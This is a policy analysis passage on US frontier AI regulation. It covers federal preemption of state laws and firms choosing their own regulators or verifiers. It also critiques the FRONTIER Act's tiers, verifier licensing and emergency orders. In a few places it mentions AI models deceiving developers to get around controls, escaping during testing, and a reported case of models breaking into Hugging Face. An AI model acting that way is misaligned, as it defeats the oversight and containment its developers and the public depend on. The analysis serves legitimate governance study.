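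Broad preemption has opponents in both parties. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the June draft's three-year freeze, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican in Congress, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. State lawmakers have an interest in keeping their powers, but some accept limits on them. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states dealt with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. He still intends to reintroduce his frontier AI bill in Utah.

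Safety advocates disagree about how much to give up for a federal law. Bullock rejected the June draft because of its broad preemption, but thought it reasonable to replace state rules on catastrophic risk with strong federal ones on the same subjects. He later called the July bill the best AI safety bill in any jurisdiction. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the July bill improved on the draft but still objected to its preemption. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

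A federal minimum would suit Butler's approach but would not give industry the uniform rules it wants. Because developers sell the same model nationwide, the strictest state could set the standard for the whole country. Residents of other states would then bear part of the cost of a rule they had no vote on. They would also share any gain in safety, so a state that pays the full cost of enforcement may do too little of it.

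Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective. The July bill sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, so California's usual 15 days would be weaker. Fines are harder to compare. The bill allows $1 million for each day that a violation continues, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for a repeat violation, so the federal fine is larger for a violation that lasts a month but smaller for one that lasts a day. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring courts to compare the laws one duty at a time. To preserve a second check without giving several regulators a veto, it could also let states add reporting and inspection requirements but allow only the federal regulator to block a model's release.

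## When firms choose their regulator or private verifier

Adding a second regulator catches more dangerous models if either regulator can block a model, but it makes the public less safe if a developer needs approval from only one and can choose which. Suppose again that each regulator misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, with independent errors. When the developer can choose, a dangerous model is stopped only if both regulators detect the danger, which happens 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so 36 per cent get through. With five regulators to choose from, 67 per cent would get through (1 − 0.8⁵).

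Weaknesses that two regulators share ruin the benefit of giving each a veto, but they limit the damage when developers can choose between the two. A developer gains less from trying a second regulator if it tends to reach the same decision as the first. If half of each regulator's misses have a common cause, as in the earlier example, about 29 per cent of dangerous models get past at least one of the two.

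These figures assume that a developer can try another regulator after a refusal, or can tell in advance which one will approve its model. If the developer had to pick one blindly and accept its decision, the miss rate would stay at 20 per cent. A law could make every refusal binding on all the regulators until the developer fixes the fault or wins an appeal. But developers would still learn over time which regulator was lenient, and go there first. If one regulator missed 20 per cent of dangerous models and another missed 50 per cent, careless developers would all choose the second.

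### The case for letting firms choose

Letting firms choose their regulator or verifier can make regulation cheaper. In the earlier example of corrupt officials, two officials who each controlled a necessary approval charged more in total than a single official would have. If approval from either were enough, each could win all the business by charging slightly less than the other. This competition would push the price down towards the cost of the work, and would also reduce pointless paperwork and delay.

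Letting firms choose also rewards better methods, because a private verifier that found a faster way to detect a danger could win clients with it. And a developer that a minister wanted to punish could move to a regulator the minister did not control.

A developer that chooses its own regulator may choose a lenient one, because other people bear most of the risk. Suppose strict testing costs a developer $30 million more than lenient testing and prevents $200 million of expected harm, $10 million of which would fall on the developer. The developer is $20 million better off with lenient testing, even though this exposes other people to $190 million more in expected harm. Choosing the most lenient regulator is called charter shopping, after the charters under which American banks operate. A regulator that depends on its clients' fees has a reason to give them what they want.

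Reputation gives firms some reason not to choose a lenient verifier, since a developer that sells to banks and hospitals may want approval from a respected one. But customers care mainly about risks to themselves, and the worst risks from frontier models fall largely on other people.

### The Office of Thrift Supervision

American banks choose their regulator by choosing their charter. Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989, after a wave of thrift failures. Thrifts are savings institutions that must hold most of their assets in mortgage lending. The OTS was part of the Treasury but was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it lost income when a firm switched to a charter under another regulator.

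Countrywide Financial felt under pressure from its federal supervisors, and in the spring of 2007 it switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which promised more flexible oversight of its mortgage lending, according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in the blog post *executives at the giant mortgage lender simply switched regulators* (Don the Libertarian Democrat, 2008). Calculated Risk's *WaPo* (2008) quotes the same article as saying that the OTS let lenders' reserves against losses fall to a historic low.

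Several large thrifts failed in 2008. The biggest, Washington Mutual, had more than $300 billion in assets and had supplied 12 to 15 per cent of the revenue of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). A Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, ranks its collapse among the most spectacular recent failures of federal bank regulators. The OTS had also allowed IndyMac, another of the failed thrifts, to backdate new capital. In *The Second S&L Scandal*, the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, accuses the OTS of tolerating ever riskier loans and acting slowly as the thrifts' finances worsened. Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

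This is strong evidence of poor supervision, but it does not show that competition for fees was the cause. Donelson and Zaring looked for signs that it was in *Requiem for a Regulator* (2011), and Zaring summarises the results in *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). Thrift shares did at most marginally worse than bank shares during 2008. Firms that had recently switched to or from a thrift charter had similar returns to those that had not, though few had switched. *Scoundrel or Scapegoat?* compares the OTS with the three other federal bank regulators on several measures and concludes that it was not consistently the worst.

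Thrifts had to concentrate on mortgages, so a housing crash would have hurt them even under an excellent regulator. That makes it more impressive that they did nearly as well as banks. But 2008 share returns leave out losses from the year before and do not measure harm to borrowers or the deposit insurance fund. The comparison also cannot detect a race to the bottom in which every regulator took part. The main regulator of national banks was also funded by fees, and if it had relaxed its standards to keep its clients, banks and thrifts would have done equally badly. Zaring does not regard the results as definitive.

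Other evidence suggests that banks can benefit from switching supervisors. Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2014 that their ratings tended to improve after a switch. The Dodd-Frank Act now generally bars a bank from changing its charter while it is under a serious enforcement order. An AI law could similarly bar a developer with an unresolved safety problem from changing its regulator or verifier.

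### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when firms can no longer choose their auditors. Since 1996, many polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions in three seasons and report to the state's pollution board. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

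The researchers worked with the pollution board and randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system, which ran for two years:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
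4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat checks more closely earned more.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, often by a small margin. The new system made such false readings 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

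The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which the pollution board punished most harshly. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated fall in emissions also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

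Duflo and colleagues could not test each part of the system separately, but reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay had an effect of its own. The researchers also expected the parts to support each other. Repeat checks alone, for example, would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still brought an auditor new clients.

The experiment is the best available evidence on who should choose the auditor, because plants entered the new system at random. Many private auditors kept working, which shows that firms can lose this choice without a monopoly being created. An AI safety regulator could assign verifiers at random, pay them from a levy on developers and repeat a fifth of their tests on stored copies of the models. If a verifier falsified ten results, there would be an 89 per cent chance that the regulator repeated at least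 one of those tests (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Repeat checks are less effective for AI. In Gujarat, the engineers could measure the same pollutant again at the same outlet. Repeating an AI test can expose a false report, but if the test cannot detect a danger, the repeat will miss it too.

### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) would let companies keep their choice of verifier and discipline the verifiers instead. Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which could be subject to such a scheme. Their starting point is that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry makes political choices without democratic control when it writes its own standards.

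Under this proposal, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the field must hire one of them but can switch to another. The private regulators write the detailed requirements, monitor their clients and, if the government authorises it, fine them. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke a licence. If this works, private regulators compete only on cost and efficiency, because one that attracted clients by being lenient would lose its licence.

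Hadfield and Clark expect the prospect of profit to attract engineers and investors who would never work for a government agency. A private regulator licensed by several countries could also check a company once for all of them, even if each country set different targets.

They acknowledge that private regulators may help clients cheat, and that a market needs enough clients to support several competitors. Competition will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, and frontier AI is close to that situation. They also suggest that a government would find it easier to oversee five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies. But with only five frontier developers, it could have as many verifiers to oversee as developers.

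*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), an earlier version of the proposal, examines the credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay. Since the 1970s the agencies have collected their fees mainly from the borrowers they rate. No official checked the accuracy of the ratings, and American law shielded the agencies from many lawsuits. By 2008, so many American financial rules relied on the ratings that nobody believed the government would withdraw its recognition from a leading agency. That year, many mortgage securities with the highest rating turned out to be junk.

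Their more hopeful example is a programme in which five countries accept a single audit of a medical device manufacturer. The manufacturer buys the audit from one of several approved organisations, and officials accompany some of the auditors to check their work. Between January 2017 and August 2018, the number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 to 2,711. This shows that manufacturers liked having a single audit, but it doesn't show that their devices became safer.

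### How to pay a verifier

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled a regulatory market mathematically to find out how a government should pay private regulators. In their main example, each regulator chooses between careful testing, which detects 60 per cent of unsafe developers, and careless testing, which costs 1 unit less but detects none. Developers see how carefully their regulator tests before they decide whether to work safely. Unsafe developers work faster and are more likely to reach the market first, but they risk a disaster. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the speed of a safe competitor. Over time, regulators and developers copy whichever strategies have earned the most.

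The researchers compare two kinds of payment, each worth 1.2 units per developer. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe developer. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator misses an unsafe developer. The table shows what a regulator earns if developers work safely only when they face careful tests.

| | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
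|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careful regulator deters its clients from unsafe work, so it has nobody to catch and loses money. Regulators learn to be careless, and developers go back to working unsafely. Under the vigilant payment, a careful regulator keeps its 1.2 units, while a careless one loses them. Many regulators then test carefully, provided the payment exceeds the extra cost of doing so.

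Bova and colleagues found that a government regulator would prevent more unsafe work than private regulators with the same detection rate, but hold back more projects worth the risk. This finding depends on the assumption that government officials always test carefully, while private regulators stop doing so when it no longer pays.

The model leaves out charter shopping, because it matches developers to regulators instead of letting them choose. It also leaves out capture and assumes that the government discovers every miss. A small extension of the formula shows how much these assumptions matter. Let g be the vigilant payment, c the extra cost of careful testing, q the chance that the government discovers a miss, and f the extra fee that a developer will pay for leniency. A careful regulator earns g − c, and a careless one with an unsafe client earns f + (1 − q)g on average. Careful testing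 therefore pays only if

qg > c + f, or equivalently q > (c + f) / g.

With a payment of g = 1.2, a careful-testing cost of c = 1 and no extra fee, the government must discover more than 83 per cent of misses. If it discovers only 10 per cent, the payment must be more than ten times the cost of careful testing. An extra fee for leniency makes the condition harder to meet, and Bova and colleagues expect developers to pay more to regulators they think will evaluate them favourably. A fine or the loss of a valuable licence would have the same effect as a larger g, but it also depends on the government discovering the miss.

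### Protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary market. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) when someone else misused their models. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful developers, or harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during an internal test.

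Ball argues that judges and juries are badly placed to write the first safety standards for frontier AI, and that the law does not usually make telephone companies pay for frauds committed by phone. But the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to prevent misuse, and a trial can reveal internal documents. The public would lose some of this deterrence and disclosure in exchange for the certificate, so the exchange is worthwhile only if the private bodies are good at their work.

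To deter charter shopping, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a private verifier's licence for negligence, every developer that verifier certified should lose its protection. Suppose a lenient verifier saves a developer $10 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $50 million before it could get a new certificate. The developer should then avoid the lenient verifier if it expects more than a 20 per cent chance of revocation each year. If the commission usually discovers negligence only after a disaster, the chance of revocation will be far lower.

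The commission is also less likely to revoke a verifier's licence because the penalty is so severe. With only two or three verifiers, revoking one licence could remove protection from much of the industry, including developers that had done nothing wrong. The government had the same difficulty with the credit rating agencies. A better first penalty would be to fine the verifier and bar it from taking new clients, which would give existing clients time to move.

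### Can a government measure the outcomes?

Each version of the market depends on the government being able to tell good verifiers from bad ones. This is realistic when harms are frequent. A government can compare accident rates among the self-driving cars that different verifiers oversee, or count fraudulent payments at the banks each verifier checks.

Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier models is much less encouraging. The goal is to stop the models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. A group of experts would decide whether a verifier's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable, rather than waiting to count attacks. The experts would therefore be judging methods, even though the proposal's main attraction is that government can judge results and leave methods to the market. Ball would postpone setting specific outcome targets until more data on harms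 exist. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, wants them to be accountable for real-world outcomes, though its chief executive also says that AI is "hard to measure".

The small number of models makes the problem worse. If five verifiers share 40 models a year equally, and 5 per cent of the models are dangerous, each verifier would see a dangerous model about once every two and a half years. To distinguish reliably between a verifier that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and one that catches 60 per cent, the government would need results from about 80 dangerous models for each. Collecting them would take about 200 years, even if the government eventually learned whether every model was dangerous.

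Planted test cases could provide 80 dangerous models much sooner, and repeat checks could show whether verifiers report their results honestly. The government can therefore measure some of what it needs to know. But the people who build the planted models and judge the repeat checks must be about as skilled as the verifiers. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own technical experts. For frontier models, it might need nearly as many as if it did the testing itself.

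### The licensing body is still a monopoly

A developer that dislikes its verifier can move to another, but neither the developer nor the public can choose another licensing body. That body decides what counts as safe enough, who may act as a verifier and which failures to punish. If its standard is too low, every verifier can meet it while approving dangerous models. If it is hostile to a particular developer, it can pressure any verifier that takes that developer as a client.

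The licensing body also has the incentives of any other single regulator. Revoking a verifier's licence means admitting it was wrong to grant it, so the body may overlook the verifier's mistakes to protect its own reputation. Verifiers are also a second industry, alongside developers, that can try to capture the licensing body. Both may prefer an easy standard, and the body's officials may hope for jobs with either.

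The best compromise is to let verifiers compete on their methods without letting developers choose who checks them. The licensing body could assign verifiers at random, pay them from a common levy and send more work to those that do best on planted test cases. A developer could still challenge an assignment because of a conflict of interest, or appeal against a refusal. The legislature's own auditor should plant some of the test cases, so that the licensing body is not the only judge of its own choice of verifiers.

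## The regulator proposed in the US FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would create a licensing body of this kind inside the US Commerce Department. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the safety rules and license private verifiers. The Commerce Secretary would decide whether to halt a dangerous model. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had joined the scheme, would have to sue to collect a fine.

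The July text from the US House of Representatives leaves out two powers that strong regulators usually have. The Under Secretary could refuse a licence to a verifier but not to a model. They could demand a verifier's full report and supporting evidence, but would have no right to enter a developer's premises or test a model, so the regulator would depend on what developers show their verifiers.

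### Whom the bill covers

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones. The dollar amounts cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
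| Large | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor each year, register, and regularly summarise the risks of using models internally |
| Very large | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed private verifier, which assesses the developer at least every six months |

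In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the focus on the largest developers as a way to protect the public without undermining innovation. But a developer must have revenue as well as spending to fall into the upper tiers. A company that had spent $10 billion on training but sold nothing would not need a safety framework, auditor or verifier, even though a model can escape during testing, before it has any customers.

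The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill says to take technical advances into account. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter as many in two years, and its developer would fall outside the law. The rule does prevent the agency from extending its own reach, which Niskanen's theory predicts it would try to do. Congress could keep that protection by allowing a lower threshold only if both chambers approved it.

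The bill covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Helping criminals commit 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each would not qualify. This narrow definition is reasonable for a frontier safety regulator because other agencies can deal with fraud.

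Incident reporting is broader, because developers must report stolen model weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. These reports would give the regulator the data on near misses that it needs to judge its own performance. However, the bill does not specifically require developers to keep models contained during testing. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment language (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

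### A cost-benefit test with no values

Verifiers would judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these levels as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This standard is close to the approval rule described earlier.

The bill does not set values for the harm or the benefit, or require the Under Secretary to set them. A verifier that put a higher value on a model's benefits would accept a greater chance of danger, and developers would prefer that verifier. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting the values in the minimum requirements for assessments, but Congress would then have left a political choice to an unelected official.

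The test could also excuse a developer from using a cheap safeguard. Suppose a model has an expected benefit of 50 and an expected catastrophic harm of 40. A safeguard that costs 1 would cut the harm to 5. The model passes without the safeguard because its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, even though the safeguard would raise the net benefit from 10 to 44. A better standard would also require every safeguard that prevents more harm than it costs.

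More seriously, the bill does not expressly require developers to meet the standard. A developer must follow its own published framework, and the Under Secretary can set minimum requirements for frameworks. If a verifier finds the developer's protections inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The government could fine the developer for not replying, but the bill has no penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix inadequate protections before a catastrophe is imminent.

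### An Under Secretary created in a definition

The bill creates the post of Under Secretary in one sentence of its definitions, which says that the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. The Commerce Department's other under secretaries must be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The arrangement is probably lawful, because the Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint lower-ranking officers. However, senators could not question or reject the person who writes the country's AI safety rules. The bill also sets no qualifications or fixed term, and does not exclude people who have just left a frontier developer. *Trump v. Slaughter* limits how far Congress can protect such officials from dismissal, but does not stop Congress from setting qualifications or requiring Senate confirmation.

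The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue rules on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. Systems for receiving incident and risk reports would be due by the same deadline. The public must be able to comment on draft rules. If appointing the Under Secretary took 45 days and the comment period lasted 60, only 75 days would remain to hire staff, draft all the rules and answer the comments. With so little time, the agency would be tempted to borrow wording offered by developers, who would have the most experts available to write it.

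The bill does not say what happens if the Under Secretary misses a deadline. Large developers would still have to publish frameworks, usually a year after enactment. But very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with capacity to take clients, so the duty would never begin if the Under Secretary licensed no one. If the rules took 180 days and the first licence another six months, the duty would begin about two years after enactment, and the first assessment might arrive six months later.

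The bill authorises no money for the office and gives it no special power to hire or pay technical staff. Large developers would pay a fee that covers only the cost of registering them. Limiting the fee in this way avoids the pressure for speed that came with the FDA's user fees, but it leaves the office dependent on whatever Congress and the Secretary choose to give it. Congress could fund the office without an authorisation in this bill, but it would not have committed to doing so.

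Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill lets any member of the public, including an employee, report a critical safety incident in confidence, but the Under Secretary is required to review only developers' reports and may ignore the public's. The channel also covers only incidents, not violations such as a misleading safety framework, and the bill does not protect employees from dismissal. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

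### CAISI and the earlier draft

Obernolte and Trahan had previously planned to use an existing body, which the Commerce Department launched in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The next year, the department made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since changed the name to CAISSI. The centre tests American and foreign models and helps to develop standards, but has never been able to compel developers to cooperate.

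The Great American AI Act, a draft the sponsors released in June 2026, would have established CAISI in law. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), CAISI's director would have overseen model evaluations and, like the later Under Secretary, been chosen by the Commerce Secretary. The sponsors say the draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, up from the current $15 million, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If each expert cost $300,000 a year including overheads, $15 million would pay for 50 and $100 million for about 330, before any spending on computing power. The draft also included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper.

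The FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI, perhaps partly because the sponsors split their draft among committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House Science Committee approved 11 bills containing most of the package, while the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In June, the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's separate bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress could therefore fund CAISI in one law and create the Under Secretary in another, without requiring them to work together.

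Developers may share more with CAISI if it stays separate from the new office, because it could not punish them. But the new office would need experts immediately, and CAISI already struggles to keep its own. Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, who had joined in 2024 as head of AI safety, both left in mid-2026. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in leadership and staff have affected the centre's capacity and independence. The most practical arrangement would be for CAISI to test models at the Under Secretary's request, with its own budget and a legal right to publish its findings.

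The White House has also given important testing work to other agencies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked frontier developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. An earlier version would have allowed up to 90 days, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The final order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of developing classified tests. The choice makes sense for cyberattacks, which the NSA and CISA know a great deal about. But it spreads scarce expertise across the government, and the FRONTIER Act does not require these agencies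 to share their results with the Under Secretary.

### What developers could hide

Developers could redact their own reports before publishing them, removing trade secrets, details of cybersecurity and safeguards, and anything that might endanger public safety or national security. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, and generally give the Under Secretary the full version. The rules on annual audits are less clear, because one provision gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted report while another appears to require the full one.

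The bill sets a stricter rule for verifiers' reports, which a developer could redact only as far as "reasonably necessary". The Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction within 30 days, but researchers and journalists could not. The bill also exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from freedom of information requests, so the public would have no independent way to challenge an Under Secretary who accepted too many redactions.

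Congress would receive a yearly report on incidents from 2028, but the report would give only anonymous, combined figures. If it listed six losses of control, legislators could not tell whether six developers had one each or one developer had all six. The second case would call for a very different response. A confidential annex naming the developers would solve this without exposing their secrets to the public.

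### Licensing the verifiers

To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate, and could consult expert panels on particular dangers. Verifiers could hire specialist subcontractors but would remain responsible for the subcontractors' work.

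Once hired, a verifier would have a right of access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems. It would send each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to soften bad news before the Under Secretary sees it. If a verifier learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings, which would allow the kind of repeat checks that worked well in the Gujarat experiment on pollution auditors.

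Unlike that experiment, the July bill lets each developer choose its own verifier. Verifiers would get their income from the industry they have to be independent of. Suppose five very large developers share four verifiers. Three of the verifiers would have only one client each, and would lose all their income from this work if that client left. They would depend on that client far more than the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on Washington Mutual. The bill bans the separate annual auditors from accepting pay that depends on their findings, but it leaves verifiers' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules.

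The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence after finding any of several faults, including a misleading plan, a loss of independence or obsolete methods. Another such fault is approving models that turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That exception is fair, but it encourages verifiers to protect their licences by listing every conceivable weakness, which makes it harder for the developer and the regulator to see which problems matter. Requiring verifiers to estimate the probability of each danger would help, because the regulator could later check how accurate the estimates were.

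The bill bans verifiers from knowingly making misrepresentations but sets no fine for doing so, although general federal law makes it a crime to lie to the government. It also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the verifier's wilful misconduct caused it. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier even for wilful misconduct. Developers do not get this protection.

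Without some protection from liability, few organisations would become verifiers, since one successful claim could be worth many times a verifier's annual revenue. But immunity for ordinary negligence gives verifiers less reason to be careful, so the threat of losing their licence matters more. That threat is weak if there are only a few verifiers and the government cannot easily replace one. A cap on damages, backed by compulsory insurance, would keep the work affordable and give insurers a reason to examine how well verifiers do their work.

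GAO, Congress's auditor, would report each year on the market for verifiers, including their number, capacity and independence. The first report would be due a year after enactment, possibly before any verifier had finished an assessment. The bill does not require GAO to check whether verifiers find real dangers, or whether the Under Secretary licenses them well. Congress could add both tasks and fund GAO to plant test cases among genuine ones.

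### Emergency orders

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover only certain users or functions, and would also apply to new versions of the model. It could not recall copies of published weights that unconnected people had already downloaded. The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
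2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, which the Secretary must hold and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner.
4. Before it expires, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but needs a new finding each time.

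Breaking an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to ten years in prison. The prison term may matter more, because a developer with annual revenue of $36.5 billion earns $100 million a day, and the maximum fine would take only a tenth of that.

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which would have to handle the case quickly. The court could overturn an order that was unlawful or arbitrary, but could not simply replace the Secretary's judgement with its own. Filing a case would not suspend the order. The government could therefore act much faster than under Anthropic's leaked draft, which would require it to persuade a judge first.

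Courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds. A Secretary who wanted to punish a developer could therefore halt its new model for up to 45 days and then let the order expire without defending it in court. If the model would be obsolete in nine months, the developer would lose about a sixth of the model's useful life. The hearing would offer some protection, but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. Letting courts review provisional orders after, say, 14 days, while the orders stayed in force, would make this abuse riskier for the Secretary.

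A missed deadline could also allow the release of a dangerous model. If the developer requested a hearing on day ten and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days would remain to issue a final order. If the Secretary missed that deadline, the provisional order would expire. The Secretary could not issue a final order without a provisional order in force, and could not issue a second one on the same facts. The bill should let the Secretary ask a court for a short extension.

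Four congressional committees would receive a copy of each order within three days, along with the reasons for it and any technical assessment. They would also receive a report on the use of the power to issue orders at least twice a year. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

### The only federal route

Section 8 would provide the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block any attempt to do so by other means. The clause addresses a problem that arose in June 2026, when the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models. The Commerce Department rescinded the controls at the end of the month. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, complained that the government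 had used improvised and possibly unlawful powers without giving the company due process.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to give reasons, hold a hearing if asked and obey time limits. But these requirements apply only when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the official reason for acting. An administration could try to avoid them by citing espionage or trade policy instead. The courts would then have to decide what its real reason was.

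The drawback of this protection is that nobody else in the federal government could act if the Secretary failed to. If the NSA or CISA were certain that a model was about to enable a disastrous attack, they could only try to persuade the Secretary. Even the Under Secretary, who would know the most about the verifiers' reports, would only have a right to be consulted.

### If the Secretary wrongly declines to act

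A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to reply, and does not require the Secretary to explain a decision not to act or report it to Congress. The twice-yearly reports cover orders issued, renewed or ended, so a committee might not learn from them that the Secretary had rejected a warning.

A developer can challenge an order at a hearing, in court and on appeal. A lawsuit to force an order would probably fail, because American judges rarely review decisions not to enforce the law. Participating state attorneys general could receive verifiers' reports and sue over violations of the act, but they could not issue an emergency order. The president could pressure or dismiss a Secretary who did not act, but this would not help if the president also opposed the order.

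The Commerce Secretary also has weaker reasons to act than the head of a dedicated safety agency would have. The department promotes American business, and the harm from halting a leading model would be immediate and obvious. Personal interests could also matter. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, influenced his decisions on chip exports. An inquiry does not prove misconduct. The bill creates conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers but not for the Secretary or Under Secretary, who would remain subject only to general federal ethics rules.

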